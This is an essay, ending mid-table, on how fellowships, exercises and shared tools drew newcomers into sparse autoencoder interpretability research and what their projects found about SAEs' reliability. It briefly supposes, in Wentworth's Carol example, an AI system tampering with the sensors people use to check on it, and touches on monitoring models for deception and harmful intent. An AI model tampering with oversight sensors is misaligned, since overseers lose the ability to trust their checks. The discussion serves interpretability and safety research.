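Twelve of the 15 SAE papers on these lists have Nanda, Lee Sharkey or Arthur Conmy as an author. Sharkey had helped start this line of work at Conjecture and supervised Cunningham's paper. Conmy was once a scholar in Nanda's stream and had become a mentor by summer 2024. He now leads an applied interpretability team under Nanda at Google DeepMind.

Nanda's own papers show that his stream turned to SAEs after summer 2023. He is an author of six papers on the lists up to that summer, and none is about SAEs. Their subjects include how models represent sentiment and what a single attention head in GPT-2 small does. He is an author of nine papers on the next two lists, and seven are about SAEs. One of the two exceptions is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors.

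| Cohort | Papers with Nanda as an author | About SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 2 | 2 |
| Summer 2024 | 7 | 5 |

His stream evidently changed direction in the autumn or winter of 2023, when he also released his open copy of Anthropic's experiment. That winter's scholars were already at work when Bloom released his SAEs and the first version of SAELens in 2024. So SAELens can't have caused the initial change, though it could have helped the next cohort produce so many more papers.

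The toy replications and Cunningham's paper came before the fellowships' shift to SAEs, and McDougall wrote ARENA's first SAE exercises at about the same time as the shift. The dates fit a sequence in which promising results persuaded a mentor, who recruited people to follow up on them, and some of those people then built the tools for the next cohort.

### From tools and exercises to jobs

Some careers followed that sequence closely. Cunningham, for example, began the toy replication before he joined MATS, so the fellowship gave him time and supervision for a topic he had already chosen. He then worked on the September 2023 paper and later joined Anthropic.

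Bloom joined MATS in the winter of 2023–24. There he wrote the training code that became SAELens and worked on the paper about attention layers. By the following summer he had co-authored a paper with newer fellows on whether SAEs find a single correct set of units. MATS lists a co-founder of Decode Research, which publishes SAELens, among that summer's scholars. As a MATS fellow in summer 2023, Curt Tigges studied how language models represent sentiment, a project that did not use SAEs. He is now one of SAELens's credited authors.

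Callum McDougall had already taught and founded ARENA when he took part in MATS in summer 2023. There, he and another fellow studied a single attention head with Nanda and Conmy. That winter, having just been through the fellowship, he wrote the exercises that introduced newcomers to SAEs, many of whom hoped to enter the same fellowship. He was later first author of the *Gemma Scope 2* paper.

Adam Karvonen and Can Rager took part in MATS in summer 2024. With a third fellow, Benjamin Wright, they studied SAEs for models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where a researcher can check latents against the board, as in ARENA's OthelloGPT exercise. Karvonen and Rager then helped automate a test of SAE quality that had relied on a person to judge which latents were relevant to a task. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the widely available dictionary_learning library, was an author of both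 papers.

These examples show that the path existed, but not how many people took it or how well it worked for them. People who tried an SAE project and gave up left far fewer traces. The available career statistics cover all research topics, not just SAEs. Of the 36 scholars who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024, MATS reported that 75% had published something, including forum posts and code, and 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months of the programme. Nanda wrote in August 2025 that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK's AI Security Institute.

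At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of scholars considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. Scholars on every topic therefore had a reason to prefer a project they could finish and publish.

### The change in what mentors asked for

In February 2025, Nanda invited applications for that summer and wrote that in earlier rounds he had been "predominantly interested in Sparse Autoencoder projects". He was now less excited about them and thought they were unlikely to be a "silver bullet". He would still supervise SAE work but expected to take on a wider range of projects.

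SAEs came second on his new list, after models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Among the SAE questions, he was most interested in whether the method could be trusted. He wanted to know whether SAEs learn the right concepts, whether people's descriptions of latents are correct, and how serious feature absorption is. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over some cases that a more general one should cover. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" because another latent already responds to that word.

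The rest of the list had little to do with improving SAEs. Nanda suggested comparing a model before and after further training, directly studying behaviour that matters for safety, and gathering evidence about the field's basic assumptions. He also wanted projects that tried to beat methods from outside interpretability on a practical task, in a fair comparison. A newcomer could use an SAE for several of these, but would have to show that it helped.

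By August 2025, when Nanda was recruiting for a research phase in January 2026, his summary of interests no longer listed SAEs as a separate interest. He was now fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering a model completely. He was most interested in studying models' high-level properties, which he called model biology, and in applied interpretability, which puts the methods to practical use. He still considered SAEs a useful tool, but he warned that people could easily waste effort on them when a simpler method would do as well or better, and he advised trying the obvious thing first.

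His team at Google DeepMind, which described its new approach as pragmatic, had also stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research by the time it released *Gemma Scope 2* that December. Test results had reduced their confidence in SAEs. Nanda now wanted to supervise a different kind of project, but he kept the same kind of work test, and the exercises, libraries and pretrained SAEs were still free.

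The change would appear in published papers only after a delay. Nanda had closed applications for the winter 2024–25 cohort by September 2024, five months before he announced his new interests. Scholars in that cohort could easily have finished SAE papers well into 2025. The summer 2025 cohort was the first to apply after the announcement, and its members could still propose SAE projects.

### The streams of 2025 and 2026

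No equivalent count exists yet for these later cohorts. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows, 57 mentors, ten spotlight talks and a poster session, but doesn't list papers. Any fall in the number of SAE projects is therefore an inference from the well-documented fall in Nanda's interest.

MATS's growth probably reduced the share of its research that was on SAEs in any case. Even if all eight of Nanda's scholars in summer 2025 had worked on SAEs, they would have made up only about 8% of the cohort, compared with 16% for his group in the winter of 2023–24. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's programme was to be the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Its examples of research groups include Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, whose best-known work is on control.

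Anthropic's mentors run a shared stream at MATS, which MATS lists as covering control and scalable oversight, two of the areas it had wanted to expand in 2024. In this stream, mentors pitch ideas at the start, and fellows try them out for about a week before stating their preferences. From the second week, each fellow works on an assigned project, usually under the person who pitched it. MATS says elsewhere that fellows can also pitch their own projects.

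A one-week trial may favour ideas that give quick results, much as Nanda's work test did. But fellows now mostly try out ideas proposed by Anthropic's researchers, so they are unlikely to work on an easy method unless one of those researchers wants to use it.

The application process has also become broader. MATS's *Winter 2026* describes how people first apply to general tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then choose particular mentors' streams. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. It also moved from two fellowships a year to three. A newcomer in 2026 could therefore find far more alternatives to SAE research than one who applied in 2023.

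MATS's public list of the research agendas its fellows helped develop still begins with SAEs. Because the list covers past work, it could give applicants an outdated idea of what mentors now want.

### The number of people working on SAEs

A 2025 review of AI safety research estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people working full time were studying sparse autoencoders. That is roughly 10% to 20% of the size MATS estimated for the whole field in early 2024. The comparison is loose because the field had probably grown since then and MATS counted people rather than hours.

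The 16 fellows on SAE papers from summer 2024 supplied only a small part of such a total. If they all worked on SAEs for the full ten weeks, they put in 160 weeks, or about three person-years. If they had all stayed for a six-month extension too, they would have put in about 11 person-years. Fellows working at that rate in 2025 would have done between 3% and 22% of the estimated work, depending on which ends of the two ranges are right.

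Most of the work on SAEs must therefore have come from people who were not then on a MATS fellowship, including former fellows who had moved to companies or other research groups. MATS's influence could still have been larger than its share of the hours, since its alumni wrote some of the tools and exercises that everyone else used. The estimate doesn't separate newcomers from experienced researchers, so we can't tell from it how many people were still entering the field in 2025.

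## What did the newcomers' projects find?

Between September 2024 and March 2025, new researchers led five papers that tested how far people can trust SAEs. Four were MATS projects, and the fifth came from LASR Labs. At least three appeared at major machine learning conferences, so they don't represent the average newcomer's project. But they show what newcomers could do with free tools and experienced supervisors, and much of what they found counted against SAEs.

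### The latent that missed "short"

The texts that activate a latent most strongly show what it responds to, but not what it misses. The LASR Labs project, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), looked for the missed cases with a spelling task, where anyone can check the right answer.

*A is for Absorption* gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a final word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, the paper trained a linear probe on the model's activations and found the SAE latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. No Gemma Scope SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did. In one SAE, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short".

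A different latent, which responded to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally did. Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. When the team removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, so the information about the first letter had moved into this latent.

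Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. The sparsity penalty causes it, much as it can make an SAE merge two features that always appear together. Suppose the word "short" has two features, "short" and "starts with S", each with strength 1. A single "short" latent that points halfway between them can reconstruct the word with an activity of about 1.41, while two separate latents would need a total of 2. The SAE still needs the "starts with S" latent for other words, so it keeps that latent but switches it off for "short". The encoder can do this by subtracting the strength of "short" from the strength of "starts with S", which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

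The team produced the same effect in a toy model with four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made one feature, present in 5% of the inputs, appear only with another, present in 25%. The SAE now switched off the general latent whenever the specific feature was present. By the calculation above, this lowers the average activity of the two latents from 0.30 to about 0.27 without reducing accuracy, so training favours it.

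Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from *Gemma Scope* and some they trained on two other models. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly replaces it. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already copied the letter to a later position in the text.

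The language-model experiments covered only spelling, so they don't show how common absorption is for the features that matter for safety. But the toy model suggests that it can happen whenever one feature implies another. Someone could label a latent "deception" after reading many examples that fit, and never notice that it doesn't activate on one specific kind of deception that has its own latent.

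### No single correct dictionary

In a 2022 report, Conjecture's researchers reasoned that two SAEs should agree if both found the true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same set of features, and reported that they do not. MATS lists the paper among the work of its summer 2024 cohort. Lee Sharkey co-wrote both the paper and the Conjecture report.

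"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that the units can't be split into simpler parts. Its test for completeness, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the combined SAE now counts it twice.

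One project compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two from *Gemma Scope*. The second-smallest GPT-2 SAE had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where that latent was active, the smallest SAE's reconstruction error was 0.589 higher than elsewhere, about twice the increase for the second-smallest SAE.

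A larger dictionary finds new features, but it also merges old ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with circles, squares and triangles that can be red, green or blue. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the six simpler features describe the same objects.

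The team trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first to find out whether real latents are combinations of this kind. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 SAE. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-SAE latents for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. The one for the Android operating system included a meta-SAE latent for Californian cities.

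As a check, the team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's pieces and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the pieces leave out much of what the original latents represent. The stitching results are stronger evidence because they depend on reconstruction error rather than a language model's descriptions.

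Leask and colleagues conclude that there is no correct dictionary size, and advise people to try several and keep whichever suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They conclude that training a bigger SAE is unlikely to find canonical units, but they don't rule out that such units exist.

### Better ways to score an SAE

Without a correct dictionary to compare against, researchers mostly scored SAEs on how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. A useless SAE can do very well on this measure. A dictionary with one latent for every activation vector in the data could reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent, yet reveal nothing about the model.

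Adam Karvonen and Can Rager spent much of their time at MATS on alternative ways to evaluate SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), they and their colleagues scored an SAE by whether deleting a few of its latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. They built on SHIFT, which Samuel Marks and others had developed to remove bias from a classifier.

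In one version, a linear classifier learns to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Its training data includes only male professors and female nurses, so it can learn gender instead of profession. The researchers then delete the latents that push the classifier towards gender, and test it on biographies with every combination of gender and job. The score is:

S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

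Each A is a classifier's accuracy on the balanced test, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If accuracy rises from 60% to 81% and A_best is 95%, the score is (81 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.6.

In the original method, a person had to decide which latents were irrelevant to the job. Karvonen and colleagues gave this task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared its ratings with 60 of their own. Agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which they considered acceptable. They found that skipping the language model gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.81, and took only seconds.

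SHIFT needs datasets in which two properties are linked, and these are scarce, so the team added a second test, targeted probe perturbation, that works on any dataset with several categories. This test deletes the latents most relevant to one category and checks whether the probe for that category gets worse while the others stay accurate. Both tests distinguished newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU from the original ReLU SAE.

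Karvonen and colleagues wanted to rank SAEs and did not try to beat other methods of erasing concepts. A higher score therefore shows that one SAE isolates gender better than another, but not that anyone should use an SAE to erase it. The researchers also choose which concepts to test, so a latent for any other concept doesn't improve an SAE's score.

These tests became part of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project that applies eight measures, including absorption, to over 200 SAEs of seven designs. One of the added measures is whether swapping latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

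The designs that reconstructed activations best were often not the best on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents together in nested groups, reconstructed activations slightly worse than several other designs. But at the usual levels of sparsity they came first on five of the eight measures, including absorption. Bart Bussmann, who co-led the study of canonical units, had developed this design with other researchers, so newcomers helped to partly fix the faults that their projects had described.

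Larger dictionaries also brought mixed results. As the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved on the usual measures, reconstruction and automatic interpretability. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most designs became worse at isolating a concept.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that several of the measures depend on a small set of labelled concepts and are noisy. On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage at removing unwanted correlations. The team suggests that such a small model may not represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work. They also acknowledge that methods without SAEs do better on several of the tasks.

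### SAEs against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few latents should need less training data or be less affected by bad labels than one that uses the raw activations. The team chose conditions in which this advantage should appear.

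They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activations at the last token. For the SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared this probe with five methods that used the raw activations.

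They then imagined a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one that scores best on validation data and uses it on new data, and asked whether this researcher does better with SAE probes among the options. Adding options can lower the score on new data. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and an ordinary probe scores 0.90, but on new data the SAE probe scores 0.87 and the ordinary probe 0.89. The researcher picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower than the ordinary probe would have.

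With plenty of clean data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team then tried the harder conditions:

| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain |
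| Changed test data | Eight datasets, with changes such as translation into another language | Often worse than ordinary probes |

In one example from the last row, a latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the team translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. An English-speaking user reading the latent's dashboard would have had no reason to suspect this.

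Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues think this result came partly from using one dataset and partly from a weak comparison. The Anthropic team had taken the highest value anywhere in the text for both latents and raw activations, a method that works well for latents but badly for raw activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave only the SAE probes access to the whole text, those probes won on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a suitable way to use the whole text.

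Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, not a verdict on SAEs. They tested one kind of task, and a better way of building SAE probes might still outperform the baseline methods. They ask anyone who tries to build one to put equal effort into the baselines. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says its results had become substantially more negative since an earlier write-up.

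### Google DeepMind's tests and the replies

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025 on a task more relevant to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. Companies that monitor chat models face this problem constantly because people invent new ways to phrase harmful requests. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team found needed little compute and worked very well. Partly because of this result and partly because of parallel work, the team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment".

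This was not a fully independent confirmation of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-authored both studies and both studies compared SAEs with linear probes. The shared authorship also means that fellows were helping to produce this kind of evidence while one of the main suppliers of SAEs was forming its view of them.

In the discussion that followed, one interpretability researcher argued that success at a task is weaker evidence for SAEs if a simpler method also succeeds. The researcher added that if simple methods often match interpretability methods, interpretability as a whole matters less than people had thought. One of the researcher's examples was the biographies task, where deleting gendered words had also worked well.

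The second lesson counts against SAEs but not against the idea of monitoring a model from the inside, because the linear probes that succeeded also read the model's internal activations.

### The tools behind the criticism

The five projects relied heavily on SAEs and software that other people had already released:

| Project | Programme | Shared resources |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | LASR Labs | *Gemma Scope*, SAELens, Neuronpedia |
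| Karvonen and colleagues, concept erasure | MATS | Public language models and datasets; the team trained and released its own SAEs |
| Leask and colleagues | MATS | *Gemma Scope*, TransformerLens, Neuronpedia |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | MATS | *Gemma Scope*, *Llama Scope*, Neuronpedia, SAEs from *SAEBench* |
| Karvonen and colleagues, *SAEBench* | MATS | *Gemma Scope*, dictionary_learning, Neuronpedia |

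Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, which a leading laboratory had trained. Without *Gemma Scope*, they could have shown it only in a toy model and a few small SAEs, and a sceptic could much more plausibly have blamed how those SAEs were trained. *Gemma Scope* also let Kantamneni and colleagues test SAEs with up to a million latents without paying to train them.

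Sharing also made the results comparable. To test whether newer designs were better, Kantamneni and colleagues could use SAEs from the *SAEBench* project that were the same size and trained on the same layer of the same model. If each design had come from a different group with its own model and data, they couldn't have separated the effect of the design from other differences.

Some of the critics had built the tools. Joseph Bloom and David Chanin are both SAELens authors. Bloom is an author of three of the five papers, and Chanin led the work on absorption. Callum McDougall of ARENA worked on both *SAEBench* and Google DeepMind's negative results, and Nanda is an author of four of the five papers. So newcomers did much of the work that weakened the case for SAEs, but often with the people who had taught them the method and who may well have suggested the questions.

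### Looking for something nobody specified

Some researchers think the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Their paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

In a probing task, the researcher names the concept in advance and has labelled examples of it. An ordinary probe on the original activations starts with an advantage, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about the text than they do. Peng and colleagues point out that the concept is also known in advance in steering, where someone wants a model to talk about a given subject. In another team's comparison, asking the model in the prompt to talk about the subject worked better than turning up a latent.

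In discovery, a researcher looks for concepts without naming them in advance. For example, a researcher might have thousands of news headlines with click counts and want to know what attracts readers. An SAE trained on numerical representations of the headlines learns many latents that are candidate explanations, such as protests or practical advice. The researcher keeps the latents that predict clicks and asks a language model to describe them. Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

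A faulty latent does less harm when it is used to suggest a hypothesis, because the researcher can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A "starts with S" latent that misses "short" would still suggest the idea of first letters, and the later test would include "short". In a monitoring system, missing "short" would be a failure.

Their other main example is an Anthropic study of what happens inside a model as it writes a rhyming couplet. Using a close relative of SAEs, the researchers found that when the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model chooses the rhyme in advance, and experiments that changed the latents supported this. A probe could also have detected "rabbit", but only if someone had thought to look for it.

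I find no fault with the distinction itself, but the evidence for it is less tidy than it looks.

The headline study and the position paper have the same five authors. Peng and colleagues also class the study by Kantamneni and colleagues as a test of known concepts, although part of it was about discovery. Kantamneni's team used an SAE latent to find wrongly labelled sentences in a dataset that marked sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models later differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In another dataset, of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the team found through a latent for punctuation that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often.

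Ordinary probes could find both flaws too, but the team noticed each flaw with the SAE first and checked the simpler method afterwards, when they already knew what to look for. This gives some support to each side. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves note that an SAE can split a result into several concepts, while an ordinary probe gives only one direction, and that Neuronpedia already has descriptions of many latents.

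Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could accept their distinction and still think that the most important problems, such as detecting harmful requests, involve known concepts. Safety research also needs discovery, to find out what undesirable habits a model has picked up in training.

Work on discovery has continued since Google DeepMind's decision. In December 2025, Nanda co-authored a toolkit for analysing data with SAEs, and other researchers have used SAEs to find differences between versions of a model. Peng and colleagues also cite newer studies in which SAEs steer models better when researchers select the latents more carefully.

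Doubts about the method have continued, and some now extend to how it is tested. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is about whether SAEs beat random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) is about the benchmarks themselves. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a framework for finding latents that mix several meanings or duplicate one another.

### How much of the work was incremental?

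Much SAE research in these years produced new designs. Karvonen and colleagues list ten from 2024 alone, which changed the network's structure, its activation function or its loss. They say most aimed at better reconstruction for a given sparsity, the measure that their own results showed to be unreliable. Newcomers and AI companies both proposed designs. OpenAI introduced the TopK SAE for language models, and Google DeepMind introduced JumpReLU.

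Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to measuring what this work achieved. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on their probing tasks. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual designs.

But probing is only one use, and the comparison covered one layer of one small model. In *SAEBench*, which used a wider set of measures, every newer design had less absorption than the original ReLU SAE, and Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40% on some measures. So a new design could be a real improvement, but the scores its inventors reported might not have shown it.

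None of these papers reports how many newcomers' projects produced only a better reconstruction score. The MATS list for summer 2024 has slightly more papers on how to judge SAEs than on new designs, but small variations on existing designs may have been more common among the forum posts and abandoned projects not on the list.

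## Did people choose these projects because they were easy or because they seemed important?

In 2024, a newcomer could change one detail of an SAE's design, train it on a small model and report a better reconstruction score within weeks. Such a project was easy to finish, but the newcomer may have had other reasons for choosing it. They may have believed that SAEs would solve superposition and make models readable. Their mentor may have wanted the work done, or they may have needed a publication to get a job. These explanations predict different things:

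| Explanation | When SAE projects should increase | What experienced researchers should do | When SAE projects should decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of entry | As exercises, libraries and trained SAEs appear | Show no special interest in SAEs, since they don't need beginners' tools | When another topic becomes easier |
| Belief that SAEs could solve superposition | After promising results | Invest in SAEs themselves | After disappointing results |
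| Mentors' preferences | When mentors who want SAE work take on more people | Propose SAE projects to the people they supervise | Soon after those mentors change their minds |
| Publications and jobs | When conferences accept SAE papers and employers hire their authors | Reward SAE papers when they hire or fund people | When reviewers and employers want something else |

All four explanations can be true at once. A mentor may favour SAEs because they believe in them, a fellow may join that mentor to get a publication, and the project may succeed because the software is good. A person may also shortlist topics by importance and then pick the easiest. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that one of them was enough, for example that SAEs would have drawn just as many people if nobody had expected them to work.

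A field can also end up with mostly easy projects even if everyone chose theirs because it seemed important, since people who chose hard projects may get no results and leave.

### The case that researchers go where results come easily

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most people in AI safety work on problems that are easy instead of problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

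His main explanation is selection. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who both enter MATS or a similar programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it really knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

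This effect can be very strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between an easy topic and a hard one. 80% get a result on the easy topic and 10% on the hard one, and only people with results stay. That leaves 40 people on the easy topic and 5 on the hard one, so the easy topic's share of the field has risen from 50% to 89%. If the next 100 newcomers split in the same proportions as the people who stayed, about 71 will get results on the easy topic and about 1 on the hard one.

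Wentworth's second mechanism operates within one person's thinking. His third character, Carol, also studies latent knowledge and notices that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders how to do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds goes back to an easier problem. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that the easier version will be useful in the short term. Wentworth thinks that in the most common case she never asks whether the easier problem helps, because the people around her act as if it does.

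His examples fit SAEs well, though they aren't about them. An SAE project nearly always produces something to show, such as a reconstruction score or a dozen latents with plausible labels. A newcomer working on SAEs was therefore more likely to have Bob's experience than Alice's.

Wentworth assumes in this essay that most researchers are avoiding the hard problems, and explains how that could have come about. He grants that selection would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. One commenter doubted that people flinch as Carol does, since the field rewards anyone who points out a new difficulty. Another compared Wentworth with the language researchers who insisted that neural networks were learning surface patterns and making no progress on real understanding. An organiser of a conference that Wentworth praised as an exception found his dismissal of the rest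 of the field too sweeping, and called SAEs exciting.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, had made a related complaint in 2023, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He thought too many junior researchers were doing interpretability. Fourteen of the 16 projects at the end of ARENA's course that June were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie called interpretability a honeypot because, in his view, it was very good at attracting technical people, most of whom would do more good working on something else.

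He included himself. By his account, he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how he could reuse it, and went into interpretability without asking many questions. He also said that researchers first studied induction heads, which language models use to copy earlier text, because they were easy to study.

These counts cover all of interpretability, and ARENA had no SAE exercises in June 2023. They also don't separate the effect of ease from the influence of teachers, since ARENA had just taught its participants interpretability and Joseph Bloom had discussed final projects with most of them.

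Segerie's account also gives a reason to doubt that people chose these projects only because they were easy. The interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and he worried about people who tried hard to get in, were rejected and lost heart. The exercises made interpretability easy to start, but someone who just wanted the easiest way into AI safety, with a mentor and a stipend, would have had better odds in many other subjects.

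Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, applies the complaint to the whole field's resources. According to the extracts in *SAE vs. RepE*, he thinks interpretability has produced almost nothing after a decade of substantial effort, and cites the disappointing SAE results at Google DeepMind. He would put more resources into representation engineering, an approach he helped develop for studying and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons. He may be right that the field put too much into interpretability, but people can do that out of sincere belief, so his argument is weak evidence about their motives.

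In one reply to the extracts, the writer still wanted research on SAEs but was less interested in projects that apply them to another model or problem without comparing them with other methods. The writer preferred projects that fix known faults, test SAEs against strong alternatives, or use them to check the field's assumptions. Free software helps most with the projects that interested this writer less. Anyone can load a trained SAE and look for latents on a new subject, but a fair comparison requires building several other methods with equal care.

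### Short feedback loops as a way to learn

The usual defence of easy projects is that beginners need them. In July 2025, Neel Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people learn interpretability by doing it, so they shouldn't read 20 papers before they start. He advised beginning with tiny projects of about two weeks, and said people can abandon one without regret if they are learning from it.

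This is sensible advice for an individual. In 12 weeks, someone can finish six two-week projects or one long one. With the shorter projects, they learn six times whether a hypothesis held up, and they can correct a bad habit after two weeks instead of three months. Nanda's earlier list of 200 problems rested on the same idea. He told readers to pick a problem that excited them and to be happy if all they got out of it was experience.

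But fast feedback is useful only if it measures the right thing. A learner working on an SAE project can see within hours whether the reconstruction improved, but may never find out whether the latents correspond to anything the model uses. The *SAEBench* results suggest that a learner could complete six quick projects and become very good at improving a misleading score. Testing a probe on labelled examples gives equally fast feedback that is usually easier to interpret.

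The defence also justifies only a small part of the work on SAEs. If every newcomer spent two months on practice projects, practice would take up only about 8% of the field's time even if half of its researchers were in their first year, and that time would be spread over every topic that suits beginners. The rough estimate for SAEs alone in 2025 was 10–20% of the whole field's size in early 2024.

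A first project can also lead to more work on the same topic. The pairs in Nanda's stream who continued their sprint projects into the research phase had good reason to, since they already had working code and a promising result. But they then spent ten more weeks on a topic they had picked partly because it fitted into a two-week sprint.

Nanda acknowledged a similar bias in his list. He concentrated on concrete problems where he thought newcomers could most easily make progress, and said he had left out many important ones that were harder to define. This didn't hurt readers who used the list for practice, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a guide to what mattered most.

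He told Wiblin that if he were allocating people efficiently, he would expect mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", because technical people find it hard to resist and it has better teaching material than newer areas such as AI control. He still wanted more talented people to join, because he thought all of AI safety had far too few. He also warned against treating people as interchangeable, and said he believed he would be much less effective in another area.

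That last point is a fair but limited answer to Segerie and Hendrycks. If someone is five times as productive on SAEs as on governance, moving them would probably be a mistake even if governance is twice as important. But a newcomer who has only tried the topics with good exercises doesn't yet know where they are most productive. Wentworth doubts that better advice on first projects would help at all. He thinks people need roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist to find a way into the hardest problems, and he wants the field to recruit such people.

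### A choice between two projects

A beginner and a funder can both reason well, agree on all the facts and still want different projects. Suppose a beginner has one fellowship and must choose between two projects. The first is a small improvement to sparse autoencoder training. The second is a new way to detect deception in a chat model, and no tools exist for that work.

| | SAE improvement | Deception detector |
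|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 70% | 10% |
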